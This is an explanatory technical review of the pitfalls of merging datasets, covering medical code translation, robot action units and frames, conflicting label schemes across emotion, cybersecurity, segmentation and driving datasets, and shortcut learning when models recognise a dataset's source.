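To find out how much this changes who counts as having a disease, Hripcsak and colleagues took nine published definitions and applied them to a New York database of more than five million patients. They searched the original codes and the converted ones, then added the patients wrongly included to those wrongly left out and divided by the number selected from the original codes. When experts translated the definitions by hand, the error was never more than 0.26%. Automatic translation gave errors of up to about 10%, and in one case over 250%. That outlier was rheumatoid arthritis, where the program had included every subtype of every translated code. Doing no translation was not harmless either, because the old ICD-9-CM definitions missed up to 2.2% of patients once the hospitals had changed to ICD-10-CM. (These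 errors measure only the translation. They don't show how many of the patients really had the disease.)

The hand-made definitions did well partly because they could combine many codes. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* tested a simpler approach on 276 disease definitions in Read codes, an older British system. The researchers tried to replace each list of codes with a single SNOMED concept and its subtypes. They found a concept for 257 definitions, but only 29 of the replacements selected exactly the same patients as the original list, and just over half had an F1 above 0.9.

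A vocabulary with fewer categories covers more codes but loses distinctions between them. *Lost in transformation* (Nestor, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) examined 585 codes for kidney disease. Of these, 558 had an equivalent among the Phecodes, broad disease groups that geneticists use, but kidney specialists rated 39% of these matches as poor and only 22% as good. One Phecode combined 51 different codes. SNOMED had matches for only 202 codes, but 200 of those matches were good. If unmatched codes count as lost, 34% of the codes kept their meaning in SNOMED and 21% in Phecodes. SNOMED's low coverage comes from the map used in the study, since OHDSI's own maps cover nearly all billing codes. Matches were also poor for some codes that were not merged with others. Of the 20 codes that had a Phecode to themselves, 60% got a poor rating, perhaps because the Phecode's name was broader than the code's.

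Maps change as well. In *Evaluating the impact of different vocabulary versions on cohort definitions and CDM*, Dymshyts, DeFalco and colleagues (2024) found that vocabulary updates had affected 343 of the 599 disease definitions they checked in OHDSI's library. For example, the old billing code for excessive menstruation used to map to a vague "finding of menstrual bleeding". After an update it mapped to a specific concept, which added nearly 30 million records to the definition of heavy menstrual bleeding. This was an improvement, but a team that ran the definition before the update would have searched different records from a team that ran it afterwards. Dymshyts and colleagues did not run the definitions, so the effect on the number of patients is unknown.

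Developers have begun to use language models to match records and codes. *Large Language Models for Automating Clinical Data Standardization* (2025) concludes that they can feasibly map clinical data to FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records. Newer systems don't rely on a model's memory for codes, since it can produce a number that looks right but belongs to another disease. The agent in *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization* (2025) retrieves candidates from OHDSI's current vocabulary, and a user supervises the choice. In *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), the language model extracts the name of each diagnosis, and the pipeline discards any SNOMED number the model proposes. The pipeline looks for an exact match to the name, then tries an official conversion table and near-exact spelling. If these fail, it accepts the concept whose name is closest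 in meaning according to another model, provided the similarity is at least 0.70. This last step is the riskiest, because names as similar as "type 1 diabetes" and "type 2 diabetes" can refer to different diseases.

The best test of such a mapping is to compare the patients selected before and after conversion, as Hripcsak and colleagues did. A good match between the codes isn't enough. *Bridging openEHR and OMOP* (2026) extends a library of conversion rules to 198 kinds of clinical record. A stated limitation is that the tests covered how well the records fit the new model, but not whether studies would reach the same results.

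### Units, clocks and frames

Numbers, like codes, depend on conventions that the file may not state. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot demonstrations, combines datasets that laboratories had gathered independently. Each action is a short list of numbers that specify how the robot should move, turn and open its gripper, but the datasets use different coordinates, units and control rates.

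Developers commonly *normalise* the actions. For each dataset and each axis, they subtract the mean μ and divide by the standard deviation σ:

z = (a − μ) / σ.

This removes differences in units. If one laboratory records centimetres and another metres, a, μ and σ are all 100 times as large in the first dataset, but z is the same. It also removes part of the difference in control rate. At the same speed, a robot that gets 5 commands a second moves three times as far per command as one that gets 15, and dividing by σ corrects for this. But a plan of ten commands still lasts two seconds on the first robot and two thirds of a second on the second.

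Normalising can't correct for a difference in coordinates. If one laboratory records movement to the left as positive and another records movement to the right as positive, the recorded movement a and its mean μ change sign between the two datasets but the standard deviation σ does not, so the normalised value z changes sign too. The same image and instruction can therefore have opposite labels in the merged data. Normalising also doesn't help if one dataset records where the gripper should go and another records how far it should move.

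Normalising can even create a difference between datasets. Suppose the mean is zero in both, but σ is 1 cm in a dataset of delicate tasks and 4 cm in one of large movements. The same 2 cm movement becomes 2 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Developers then have to multiply the trained model's output by the right σ. If they used 4 cm instead of 1 cm for a delicate task, the robot would move four times too far.

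A more reliable fix is to convert every action to the same physical frame, which requires knowing how each laboratory set up its robot. Without this conversion, a model can still learn which convention applies if it recognises the dataset from the picture. This may be easy, since *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found hardly any visual overlap between the datasets. But learning the convention this way encourages the model to rely on the background.

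Sometimes nobody knows the conversion. A depth map gives the distance to each point in an image. Laser scanners measure this in metres, but 3D films give only the *disparity*, the sideways shift of a point between the left and right pictures, with an unknown scale and offset. Disparity is larger for nearer points, and with the right scale and offset it is one divided by the distance. To train on both kinds of data, developers can convert the laser distances to disparities and use a *scale- and shift-invariant loss*:

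loss = minimum over s and t of (1/n) Σᵢ (s·dᵢ + t − dᵢ*)²,

where dᵢ is the model's disparity at point i, dᵢ* is the recorded one and n is the number of points. The best values are s = Cov(d, d*) / Var(d) and t = mean(d*) − s × mean(d), so the program can calculate them for every image before it computes the error.

Suppose the model predicts disparities of 1, 2 and 3 for three points, and the file contains 10, 14 and 18. With s = 4 and t = 6 the two agree exactly, and the loss is zero. But the model's disparities imply that the farthest point is three times as far away as the nearest, while the file's, taken at face value, imply 1.8 times. The loss doesn't penalise this difference because the offset is unknown. A model trained this way can learn which points are nearer, but not their distances in metres or even the ratios between them. Someone who knows the true distances of two points at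 different depths in a picture can solve for s and t and recover the other distances, as far as the model's prediction is right.

### What the documentation records

Many of these problems would be easier to solve if each dataset came with a description of its conventions. Croissant, a metadata format that the industry consortium MLCommons introduced in 2024, provides a standard way to list a dataset's files, licence, fields and data types, so that different tools can load it. An extension covers data collection, labelling and known biases. Croissant mainly helps with syntactic interoperability. Descriptions of what a field means are optional, so a valid file can declare a temperature column as a decimal number without specifying Fahrenheit. Software can check that the column exists and contains numbers, but not that its description is true.

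Linked data also need documentation of how often the links are wrong and for whom. The people who could supply it often work separately from those who need it. To protect privacy, one team usually links the records by name and address, and another analyses them without seeing either. *GUILD*, a set of guidelines for documenting linked data, notes that this separation can make it hard for both teams to judge how linkage errors affect the results.

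Dymshyts and colleagues had a similar difficulty with disease definitions. OHDSI's library had no field for the vocabulary version each definition was based on, so they had to guess the version from the definition's creation date, a method they concede is inaccurate.

Evidence that documentation prevents errors is harder to find. A convincing study would have several teams merge the same files, give only some of them the documentation, and count the mistakes. Until someone does this, checking the values as well as the descriptions seems wise. A rule that rejects body temperatures above 45 would catch the Fahrenheit column even if nobody had documented it, but it would not help with the dates.

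## How label sets from different datasets are combined

The codes in hospital records come from published classifications, but many other datasets use categories that one team devised for one project. Two such datasets can use the same class name but different rules for applying it. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, examined three collections of English text labelled for emotion: GoEmotions (Reddit comments), XED (film subtitles) and BRIGHTER (social media posts). They trained one model with a separate output layer, or *head*, for each collection, and used every head to score the same 2,765 texts from BRIGHTER. The head trained on BRIGHTER's labels classified 71% of the texts as fearful, compared with 8% for the head trained on GoEmotions' labels.

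The two heads still ranked the texts in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. They differed mainly in how high their probabilities were, and adding one constant, b, can correct most of such a difference:

log[p_B / (1 − p_B)] = log[p_A / (1 − p_A)] + b,

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities that two heads give the same text. Over 30 comparisons covering five emotions, the average gap between the heads' probabilities was 0.19. Choosing b only from how common the label was in each training set reduced the gap to 0.10, and fitting b to the heads' outputs reduced it to 0.08.

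For surprise, the XED and BRIGHTER heads ranked texts differently. The correlation between them on BRIGHTER's texts was only 0.33, and adding a constant can't help because it leaves the order unchanged. The choice of dataset could even reverse a finding. When Öhman and Koufakou compared tweets from 2016 and 2017, the BRIGHTER head ranked the 2016 tweets as showing more surprise, while the XED head ranked the 2017 tweets higher. Human labels showed almost no difference between the years. Some of the disagreement may come from the training texts rather than the annotators' rules, since film subtitles are not much like social media posts.

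### How labels conflict

Labels for more concrete categories than surprise can also differ in meaning between datasets. *Label Unification for Cross-Dataset Generalization in Cybersecurity NER* (Jalocha, Schmidt and Michelsen, 2025) combines four collections of cybersecurity reports in which annotators had marked organisations, software, malware and similar entities. AttackER labels the code names of hacker groups as threat actors, which the researchers mapped to "organisation", but CyNER labels them as malware. DNRTI's label "Tool" covers both malware and legitimate programs such as Word, so mapping the whole label to any one common category mislabels some of its examples.

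Even identical files can have different labels. *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?* (2026) reports 349 groups of byte-for-byte identical baby recordings whose labels conflict between collections. The most common conflict was between "discomfort" and "hungry". Some conflicts probably arose when people repackaged the files or named the folders, not because a second listener disagreed.

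Datasets also differ in *granularity*, or how finely they divide the same things. In the driving datasets compared in *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (Kennerley, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's single class "vehicle" covers five classes in Cityscapes and nine in nuImages. A program can convert the finer labels to the coarser one, but not the reverse. Classes that partly overlap are harder to reconcile. *Knowledge Distillation for Semantic Segmentation* (Backhaus, Luettel and Maehlisch, 2025) points out that A2D2 groups buses with heavy trucks, BDD100K groups heavy trucks with pickups, and Mapillary Vistas groups pickups with cars. The only class that fits all three schemes would contain buses, trucks, pickups and cars.

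Annotators may also agree on what something is but mark its boundaries differently. Cityscapes has one box for a cyclist and another for the bicycle, while Waymo and nuImages have a single box around both. In text, AttackER's annotators marked much longer phrases than CyNER's. They also marked general expressions such as "the malware", while CyNER's annotators mostly marked names.

Finally, one dataset may leave unmarked something that another marks. Jalocha and colleagues found the same sentence about the hacker group APT32 in two of their collections. Both mark the group as an organisation, but only one marks "malicious attachments" as malware. The other gives those words the same code as any ordinary word, so a program can't tell whether the annotators thought the words didn't count as malware or had no instruction to mark them.

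### A pancreas in the background

The same problem is common in *segmentation*, where a model assigns every pixel of an image to a class, such as an organ in a CT scan. Marking every organ by hand is slow, so many datasets label only one or two and treat the rest of the body as background. Ndipenoch, Miron and colleagues (2025), in *MMIS-Net for Retinal Fluid Segmentation and Detection*, note that the pancreas is foreground in the Pancreas-CT dataset but background in MSD Spleen.

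In a scan from the spleen collection, a pixel inside the pancreas is labelled "background". Suppose a model correctly gives the pancreas a probability of 0.90, the background 0.08 and the spleen 0.02. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label, here −log 0.08 = 2.53. A model that missed the pancreas and gave the background 0.90 would have a loss of only 0.11. Each such pixel therefore pushes the model towards missing the pancreas.

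The effect depends on the mix of scans. *Marginal loss and exclusion loss for partially supervised multi-organ segmentation* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) uses five collections with 692 scans in total, of which 311 have the pancreas marked. Suppose that every scan shows a pancreas of the same size and that the model can't tell the collections apart. By the averaging rule for merged sources, ordinary training would then move the model towards a pancreas probability of 311/692, or 45%, for pixels that certainly belong to the pancreas. Background would be the more likely class, so the model would leave the pancreas out.

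### Summing over the classes that a label covers

Shi and colleagues solve this by treating "background" as a coarse label. In a scan with only the spleen marked, it means "anything except the spleen". If Φ_m is the set of fine classes that label m covers, the probability of the label is the sum of their probabilities:

q_m = Σ_{n ∈ Φ_m} p_n, and loss = −log q_m.

For the pixel in the example, q is 0.90 + 0.08 = 0.98, so the loss is only 0.02. The same formula works for other coarse labels. For a pixel labeled "vehicle", q is the summed probability of car, bus and truck, and for DNRTI's "Tool" label it could be the summed probability of malware and software.

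The loss no longer penalises the right answer, but it doesn't favour it over background. If the model had given the pancreas 0.08 and the background 0.90, the loss would also be 0.02. Training raises the scores of the permitted classes in proportion to their current probabilities, so it reinforces whichever class already has the higher probability. The model has to learn what a pancreas looks like from the 311 scans that have it marked. Shi and colleagues add a second term based on the fact that organs don't overlap, which penalises any probability for the pancreas where an annotator marked the spleen. They report a clear improvement over earlier methods with no extra computation. The main drawback is that somebody has to work out which classes each label covers, and any mistakes in that list carry over into training.

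### One head per dataset

Another solution is to keep the label sets separate. The model's inner layers train on all the data, but each output head trains only on its own dataset, so a scan from the spleen collection can't give the pancreas head a false label. Ndipenoch and colleagues give every class in every dataset its own yes-or-no output, even when two classes have the same name, because the annotation rules may differ. This also allows a pixel to belong to both the liver and a tumour inside it.

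When someone uses a model with several heads, the heads may give different answers about the same object, and the user has to decide which dataset's rules to follow. A related design uses a single model that takes the organ to look for as an input. According to *Labeled-to-Unlabeled Distribution Alignment for Partially-Supervised Multi-Organ Medical Image Segmentation* (2024), such models are slow because they need several passes to find several organs.

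Separate heads avoid much of the damage from conflicting labels, but a model that uses them may perform little better than separate models. Jalocha and colleagues compared a four-headed model with four separate ones, using each dataset's original labels. The F1 scores of the four-headed model and the separate models, in that order, were 61% and 62% on DNRTI, 42% and 43% on AttackER, 60% and 59% on APTNER, and 80% and 77% on CyNER. On emotion datasets, Öhman and Koufakou's three-headed model matched the separate models on BRIGHTER and XED but scored 3.6 points lower on GoEmotions.

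### A common taxonomy

A model with a single set of outputs needs a single list of classes. In *MSeg*, Lambert, Liu and colleagues (2021) made one by hand for seven image datasets that show streets, rooms and everyday objects. They joined the original lists and merged synonymous names, which left 316 classes, then reduced these to 194 after comparing the images. A program can merge classes, but this loses detail. To keep the detail, the broader class has to be split, and somebody must look at every object in it again. COCO, for example, has one class for people, while Mapillary has separate classes for cyclists and motorcyclists. Paid annotators reclassified 221,323 objects from 31 classes, which took more than 1.34 years of work in total. Where a split would have required redrawing outlines, the researchers instead merged the classes or treated the objects as unlabelled.

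To measure the benefit, Lambert and colleagues tested models on six datasets not used for training. They scored each class by *intersection over union*, the number of pixels in both the predicted and the labelled area divided by the number in either. The harmonic mean over the six datasets was 33.1% for a model trained on a simple union of the class names, 57.6% with the common taxonomy, and 59.2% with both the common taxonomy and relabelling.

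The gain from the first step is probably smaller than it looks. The simple union got credit for a test class only if one of its own classes had exactly the same name, which explains some of its low score. On ScanNet, a collection of indoor images, it even scored higher than the taxonomy without relabelling (45.6% against 43.2%). Relabelling raised the taxonomy's ScanNet score to 48.2% but made little difference on the other five datasets, so it would hardly have been worth the work for a developer interested only in street scenes.

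The MSeg taxonomy also lost some of Mapillary's detail by merging 19 of Mapillary's classes. In a 2020 competition, the MSeg model scored 34.2% on all 65 Mapillary classes, compared with 40.4% for the winning model, SwiftNet. The MSeg model could only score zero on the 19 merged classes, and with those excluded it led by 48.3% to 43.5%. Adding one class to MSeg would mean relabelling all seven collections by hand, according to *Automatic universal taxonomies for multi-domain semantic segmentation* (2022). *Multi-domain semantic segmentation with overlapping labels* (2021) avoids this by applying a summed-probability loss to the original labels. Its model has 294 classes and remained competitive with one trained on MSeg's relabelled data, even in a test limited to MSeg's 194 classes.

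### Converting labels to one scheme

Developers who need a model for one particular dataset can convert the other datasets' labels to its scheme. Kennerley and colleagues' method, Label-Aligned Transfer, first trains a detector on each dataset and runs it on the others' images. Another model then combines each image's original labels with these predictions to produce boxes in the target scheme. For example, it can turn Waymo's single box around a cyclist and bicycle into the two boxes that Cityscapes uses. The model has no examples of a correct conversion to learn from, because no image has labels in both schemes. The method also can't add classes to the target scheme.

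The original labels are useful in such a conversion even if they are coarse. Backhaus and colleagues trained a model on Cityscapes and used it to label images from other driving datasets. Wherever an original label ruled out a class, they set that class's probability to zero. (They used the same rule to convert Cityscapes labels to the finer classes of GOOSE, an off-road dataset, where a pixel labeled "road" could become asphalt, cobblestones or a lane marking, but not grass.) They then trained a new model on all the images. It scored 78.3% on Cityscapes, compared with 73.4% for the first model and 76.8% for one trained on unconstrained predictions. On WildDash, a test of unusual and hazardous road scenes, the new model scored 66.5%, almost ten points more than the first model's 56.9%, while the model trained on unconstrained predictions did no better than the first, at 56.5%. The method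 required a hand-made mapping for each dataset, which could involve checking thousands of images.

Language models can also relabel text from scratch. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) wrote detailed definitions of 12 kinds of personal information, such as passport and credit card numbers. They had GPT-5 Mini apply these definitions to about 1.12 million examples from 77 public datasets, and relabelled two test sets in the same way. In one test set, AI4Privacy, a code was originally labelled as a passport number in a sentence that only reminded somebody to bring it. Hsu and Berlin's definition requires some sign in the text of what the number is. For five categories, 59–86% of the examples that were positive under either the original or the new labels were positive only under the original ones. In the other test set, Nemotron, the main change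 was to add labels for IP addresses inside web addresses.

The new labels may not always be better. Hsu and Berlin had two other language models judge a sample of the AI4Privacy disagreements, and these chose the new labels in 68% and 72% of cases. Some of the remaining cases were national number formats that GPT-5 Mini had not accepted as sufficient evidence. The choice of labels also changes the test results. With the same predictions, Hsu and Berlin's detector found 92% of the social security numbers in AI4Privacy according to the new labels but 24% according to the original ones. It found more than any rival in 11 of 14 comparisons under the new labels and in 9 of 14 under the original ones, so its lead does not depend entirely on Hsu and Berlin's own labels. But the rivals were other developers' models trained on different data, so the comparison can't show how much of the lead came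 from relabelling.

### When merging pays

The table compares models trained on one dataset with models trained on merged data, both tested on that one dataset. The image scores are intersection over union and the text scores are versions of F1, all in percent.

| Type of data | Tested on | Trained on it alone | Trained on merged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (MSeg) | SUN RGB-D | 43.0 | 50.3 |
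| | BDD100K | 63.4 | 68.5 |
| | Cityscapes | 77.5 | 80.4 |
| | COCO | 52.7 | 50.7 |
| Cybersecurity reports | CyNER | 73 | 67 |
| | DNRTI | 63 | 52 |
| | AttackER | 61 | 51 |
| | APTNER | 59 | 49 |
| Emotions in text | XED | 59.8 | 59.1 |
| | BRIGHTER | 71.3 | 67.2 |
| | GoEmotions | 46.8 | 41.8 |

Among the image datasets, merging mainly helped the small ones. SUN RGB-D, BDD100K and Cityscapes have between 3,000 and 8,000 images each, while COCO has 123,000. Scores on MSeg's other three datasets changed by less than half a point. The merged model also trained for longer, since it was trained on a million image crops from each of the seven datasets. Kennerley and colleagues found a similar pattern with Label-Aligned Transfer. The score for ACDC, which has 1,571 images, rose from 45.0 to 53.4, while the scores for two datasets with about 70,000 and 141,000 images fell by about one point. Training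 for twice as long brought both slightly above their original level, but Kennerley and colleagues do not report the effect of doubling the training without the added data.

A small dataset does not gain from merging if the labels conflict too much. BRIGHTER is the smallest of the three emotion datasets, and it still scored four points lower after merging. In the cybersecurity study, differences in the categories caused much of the drop in scores. A model trained on CyNER scored 38 points lower on DNRTI than one trained on DNRTI itself, but only 14 points lower when it had to find the right words without categorizing them. Jalocha and colleagues had matched the labels largely by the definitions in the original papers, and found several mistakes when they later read the data. They also had no cybersecurity expert to check the mapping and did little tuning, so a more careful merger might have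 done better.

Merging is most useful when developers don't know where a model will be used. On the six datasets that MSeg left out of training, the merged model had a combined score of 59.2%, compared with 45.8% for the best model trained on a single dataset. On two of the six, the small driving datasets CamVid and KITTI, it also did better than models trained on those datasets. On ScanNet, however, it scored 48.2%, while a model trained on ScanNet's own images scored 62.3%. Developers who already have plenty of labels from the intended setting have less to gain. For example, Backhaus and colleagues found that their method brought no improvement on Mapillary, a large and varied dataset.

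Developers can look for conflicts before merging by training a model on each dataset and comparing the models' scores on the same examples. Low agreement suggests a conflict, but the labels may not be interchangeable even when agreement is high. In 23 of Öhman and Koufakou's 30 comparisons, two classifiers' rankings of the texts had a correlation of at least 0.70. In 15 of those 23, a model trained on one dataset still had at most half the ability of a model trained on the other to separate positive from negative examples.

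## How merged data teach a model to recognise the source

Merging two datasets can mislead a model even if both define their labels the same way and every label is correct. Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 chest X-rays, and 80% of A's but 10% of B's come from patients with a certain disease.

| | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 800 | 200 |
| Hospital B | 100 | 900 |

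The rule "diseased if the image comes from A" is right for 800 of A's images and 900 of B's, or 85% of the pool. But it labels every patient at A as diseased and no patient at B, so it can't distinguish two patients at the same hospital. The merged file has a correlation of 0.70 between hospital and disease, which neither original file contains because each covers only one hospital. A *spurious correlation* is an association that is present in the training data but does not hold where the model will be used. A model that has learned to rely on one has learned a *shortcut*.

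The file doesn't need a column with the hospital's name for this to happen, as long as something in the image gives the hospital away. Training then pushes the model towards

odds of disease = odds at that hospital × evidence in the image,

where the evidence is how many times more common the visible signs are in diseased patients than in healthy ones. The odds at the hospital are 4 at A and 1/9 at B. If an image has a shadow that is three times as common in diseased patients, the odds come to 12 at A, a probability of 92%, and 1/3 at B, a probability of 25%.

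Both figures are right as long as doctors use the model only at A and B and the hospitals' patients stay the same. Doctors also take into account how common a disease is where they work. But at a third hospital with A's type of scanner and B's type of patient, the model would wrongly give 92% instead of 25%.

An average over the pool hides the problem. Researchers therefore often report *worst-group accuracy*. They sort the test cases by source and label, calculate the accuracy in each group and take the lowest:

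worst-group accuracy = minimum over d and y of P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, D = d),

where Ŷ is the model's answer. The rule in the example is right for all of A's diseased patients and B's healthy ones, and wrong for everyone else. Its average accuracy is 85% and its worst-group accuracy is zero.

According to *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues were the first to show, in a 2018 study of pneumonia detection, that a neural network can identify the hospital a chest X-ray comes from with high accuracy. They also found that training on two sources together gave better average results, on a test set from both, than training on either one. The two findings are compatible, because a model can raise its average either by using the hospital as a shortcut or by detecting the disease better.

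### How easily a model can identify a dataset

Models can also recognise the source of data that doesn't come from hospitals. In 2011, the computer vision researchers Torralba and Efros devised a test called "Name That Dataset", in which a program has to identify the dataset a picture comes from. Their classifier did much better than chance on 12 datasets. Over the next decade, developers built far larger and more varied collections, partly hoping to reduce the differences between datasets.

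Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with three of these datasets: YFCC (photos from the website Flickr), CC (captioned pictures from across the internet) and DataComp (images from Common Crawl). They trained a network on a million images from each. It named the right source for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. As a check, they also split a single dataset at random and trained a network to tell the parts apart. It could do so only by memorising individual images, which does not help with new ones.

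Liu and He tested how well a network could recognise the source dataset in all 20 possible combinations of three datasets from a set of six. Accuracy was above 80% in 16 of them. The other four all included both DataComp and LAION, which come from Common Crawl. A network that always recognised the third dataset and guessed between these two would score 67%, and the scores for these four combinations were between 63% and 72%. Datasets with a common origin seem much harder to tell apart.

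According to Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, other researchers have applied dataset classification to text and to brain scans, where one study identified the source of 71.5% of the images. Text corpora could be recognisable even without their web addresses, for instance by how their text extractors format tables.

Saleknia and Sabokrou question what the test measures. They noticed that a network with only 7,000 parameters had scored 72.4% in Liu and He's study, while 20 human experts averaged 45.4%. If the network were recognising what is in the pictures, people should have done better. They attribute the network's score to differences in image size between the three datasets. Developers resize all the images before training, typically to 224 × 224 pixels, but resizing leaves faint traces that depend on the original size.

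The researchers trained three networks to recognise which dataset an image came from, then gave them meaningless computer-generated textures. The networks assigned 75–83% of the 100 × 100 pixel textures to DataComp, which has many small images, and 49–57% of the 640 × 640 pixel textures to CC. When the researchers shrank all the images to 112 × 112 pixels and enlarged them again before training, accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. They also shrank images, restored them to their original size, and kept only the difference from the original. Networks trained on these differences scored 88–89%, better than those trained on the full images.

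The textures are good evidence that image size influences the networks. The other two experiments are harder to interpret. Shrinking an image also removes fine detail, including the edges of objects, so the drop in accuracy may reflect lost content as well as lost traces. The difference images still contain outlines.

Saleknia and Sabokrou then tried to measure content alone. They described each picture in numbers using DINOv2, a network whose training makes it less sensitive to image size. They sorted the pictures into three clusters by these numbers, without using the source labels, and the clusters matched the datasets for only 47% of the pictures. They conclude that the datasets differ little in content. However, a simple classifier trained on the source labels reached 67% with the same numbers. Clustering can miss differences in content because it groups pictures by their largest differences,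 such as landscape versus portrait, and two datasets can contain both kinds in different proportions.

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), Zeng, Yin and Liu had earlier removed different kinds of information from the images and trained a new network on what was left.

| What the network received | Sources identified (%) |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0 |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2 |
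| Maps showing the type of object at each pixel | 69.8 |
| Long captions written by a model | 66.1 |
| Short captions written by a model | 63.8 |
| Average colour of the image | 48.5 |
| Nothing (guessing) | 33.3 |

A caption contains no traces of resizing, although a very small image might lead to a vaguer caption. So the datasets do differ in content. Zeng and colleagues found more outdoor scenes with people in YFCC and more digital graphics in DataComp. The two studies suggest that networks use both content and traces of processing. A model trained on merged datasets can use either as a shortcut. A developer can reduce the traces by processing all the images in the same way, but removing a difference in content requires changing which images are included.

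Traces can also reveal the label directly. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes experiments in which researchers cut a blank 20 × 20 pixel patch from the background of every image and trained a network on the patches. For a set of face photographs, the network identified the person in about 88% of cases, compared with 3.6% for guessing. For endoscopy images, it identified the type of finding in 31% of cases, compared with 12.5% for guessing. In another study the paper cites, networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays often relied on areas outside the lungs, including text printed on the image. If all the Covid-19 images came from one collection and all the others from another, no test on those images could show whether a model had learned to detect the disease rather than the source.

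### Four collections of chest X-rays

Compton and colleagues tested how often merging does harm in practice, using four public collections: MIMIC-CXR (243,000 images), CheXpert (192,000), the National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection (113,000) and PadChest (100,000). They prepared nine yes-or-no labels: seven findings, "any of the seven" and "no finding". How common each label is varies widely between collections. For example, the pneumonia rate is 6.8% in MIMIC-CXR and 1.3% in the NIH collection.

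For each label, the experiment compared a model trained on a single collection with one trained on the same collection plus a second. Both models were tested on new images from both collections. Four starting collections, three possible additions to each and nine labels give 108 comparisons. The set-up favours merging, because the added images come from one of the two hospitals in the test.

Even so, worst-group accuracy fell in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%). It rose in the other 61, partly because the models trained on merged data had more images to learn from. When the researchers cut the merged data down to the size of the original collection, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons.

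They then checked whether the models had learned to predict disease from the hospital. Suppose the disease is more common at hospital A than at hospital B. This shortcut is then right for A's diseased patients and B's healthy ones, and wrong for the rest. A model that had only learned more about the disease should not get worse on either set of patients. In 37 of the 47 comparisons in which merging did harm, accuracy rose where the shortcut is right and fell where it is wrong. In 44 of the 47, the group with the lowest accuracy was one for which the shortcut is wrong. This is weaker evidence, since the same was true in 48 of the 61 comparisons in which merging helped.

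Part of the losses may simply come from the disease being rarer in the merged data. If the added hospital has few cases, the model will predict the disease less often everywhere and miss more patients, even if it can't tell the hospitals apart. This fits Compton and colleagues' finding that, for most diseases, additions tended to do more harm the rarer the disease was in the added collection. But a model that only predicted disease less often would do better on A's healthy patients, whom a model using the shortcut misclassifies. The pattern in the 37 cases therefore still points to a shortcut.

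The effect also depended on the disease. Adding a collection nearly always helped models detect cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) but usually made them worse at detecting pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so guessing the hospital improves a model's predictions less. Median worst-group accuracy was 36% for cardiomegaly and 16% for pneumonia, too low for any hospital to use these models as they are. The researchers also kept the training procedure the same throughout, and a developer who adjusted it for merged data might lose less accuracy.

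The models' internal values contained information about the hospital. Compton and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the values that each disease model computes for an image. It could tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly, including hospitals whose images the disease model was not trained on. The same values gave only 70–80% accuracy on the disease. The researchers also trained networks to identify the hospital from a small square at the centre of the image. With 8 × 8 pixels, about a thousandth of the picture, a network distinguished MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert from the other two collections with 99.6% accuracy. It picked the right one of the four in 73% of cases.

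The usual remedy is *balancing*, or removing images until the disease is equally common in both hospitals' data. In the example with 2,000 images, this means deleting 875 of B's 900 images of healthy patients. B then has 100 images of diseased patients and 25 of healthy ones, so 80% show the disease, the same as in A. Knowing the hospital no longer helps the model predict the disease, but balancing has removed 44% of the data.

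Balancing improved the result in 45 of the 47 comparisons where adding a second hospital had done harm. In 33 of those 45, the merged data then produced a better model than the single hospital's data alone, but in the other 12 the model was still worse. Balancing also worsened the result in 26 of the 61 comparisons where the addition had helped, probably because it discarded so many images. Overall, adding a hospital with balancing did harm in about a fifth of the 108 comparisons, down from 43% without balancing.

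Balancing can also fail when the model can't fully tell the hospitals apart. Suppose a pale band in the image can come either from the disease or from A's scanner. Even if the disease is equally common at both hospitals, the band is strong evidence of disease at B and weak evidence at A. The model learns a compromise, so when it sees the band, its estimate of the chance of disease is too high for A and too low for B. This may have happened with atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Balancing failed most often for this label, and the hospital was also hardest to recognise from those models' internal values (93% compared with 99%).

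### Robot datasets with little in common

Both hospitals had diseased and healthy patients, but some merged datasets share almost nothing. Xing and colleagues examined 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, the collection of robot demonstrations whose laboratories also used different units and coordinates. They counted 182,158 different tasks, of which only 165 occur in more than one dataset.

They worked out how strong a correlation this creates. Let u be something that matters for the task, such as which object to pick up, and v something that doesn't, such as the camera angle. The calculation uses *entropy*,

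H = −Σ p log₂ p,

which measures in bits how varied a quantity is. It is 0 if there is only one value, 1 if there are two equally common values and 3 if there are eight. The *mutual information* I(u, v) is the number of bits that knowing one quantity provides about the other. To compare datasets, Xing and colleagues divide it by the average of the two entropies:

normalised mutual information = 2·I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)).

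Suppose two datasets of equal size share no objects or camera angles, and within each dataset every object is equally likely to appear from any of that dataset's angles.

- The camera angle reveals which dataset an example belongs to. This is a choice between two equally likely options, so it is worth 1 bit. It provides nothing further about the object, so I(u, v) = 1.
- To specify an object, one needs 1 bit for the dataset plus the average entropy within the datasets. Thus H(u) = 1 + (H(u₁) + H(u₂))/2, and likewise for v.
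- Let C be the sum of the four entropies within the datasets, H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂). Then H(u) + H(v) = 2 + C/2, and the normalised mutual information is 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4).

| In each dataset | C | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| One object and one camera angle | 0 | 1 |
| Two objects and two angles | 4 | 0.5 |
| Eight objects and eight angles | 12 | 0.25 |

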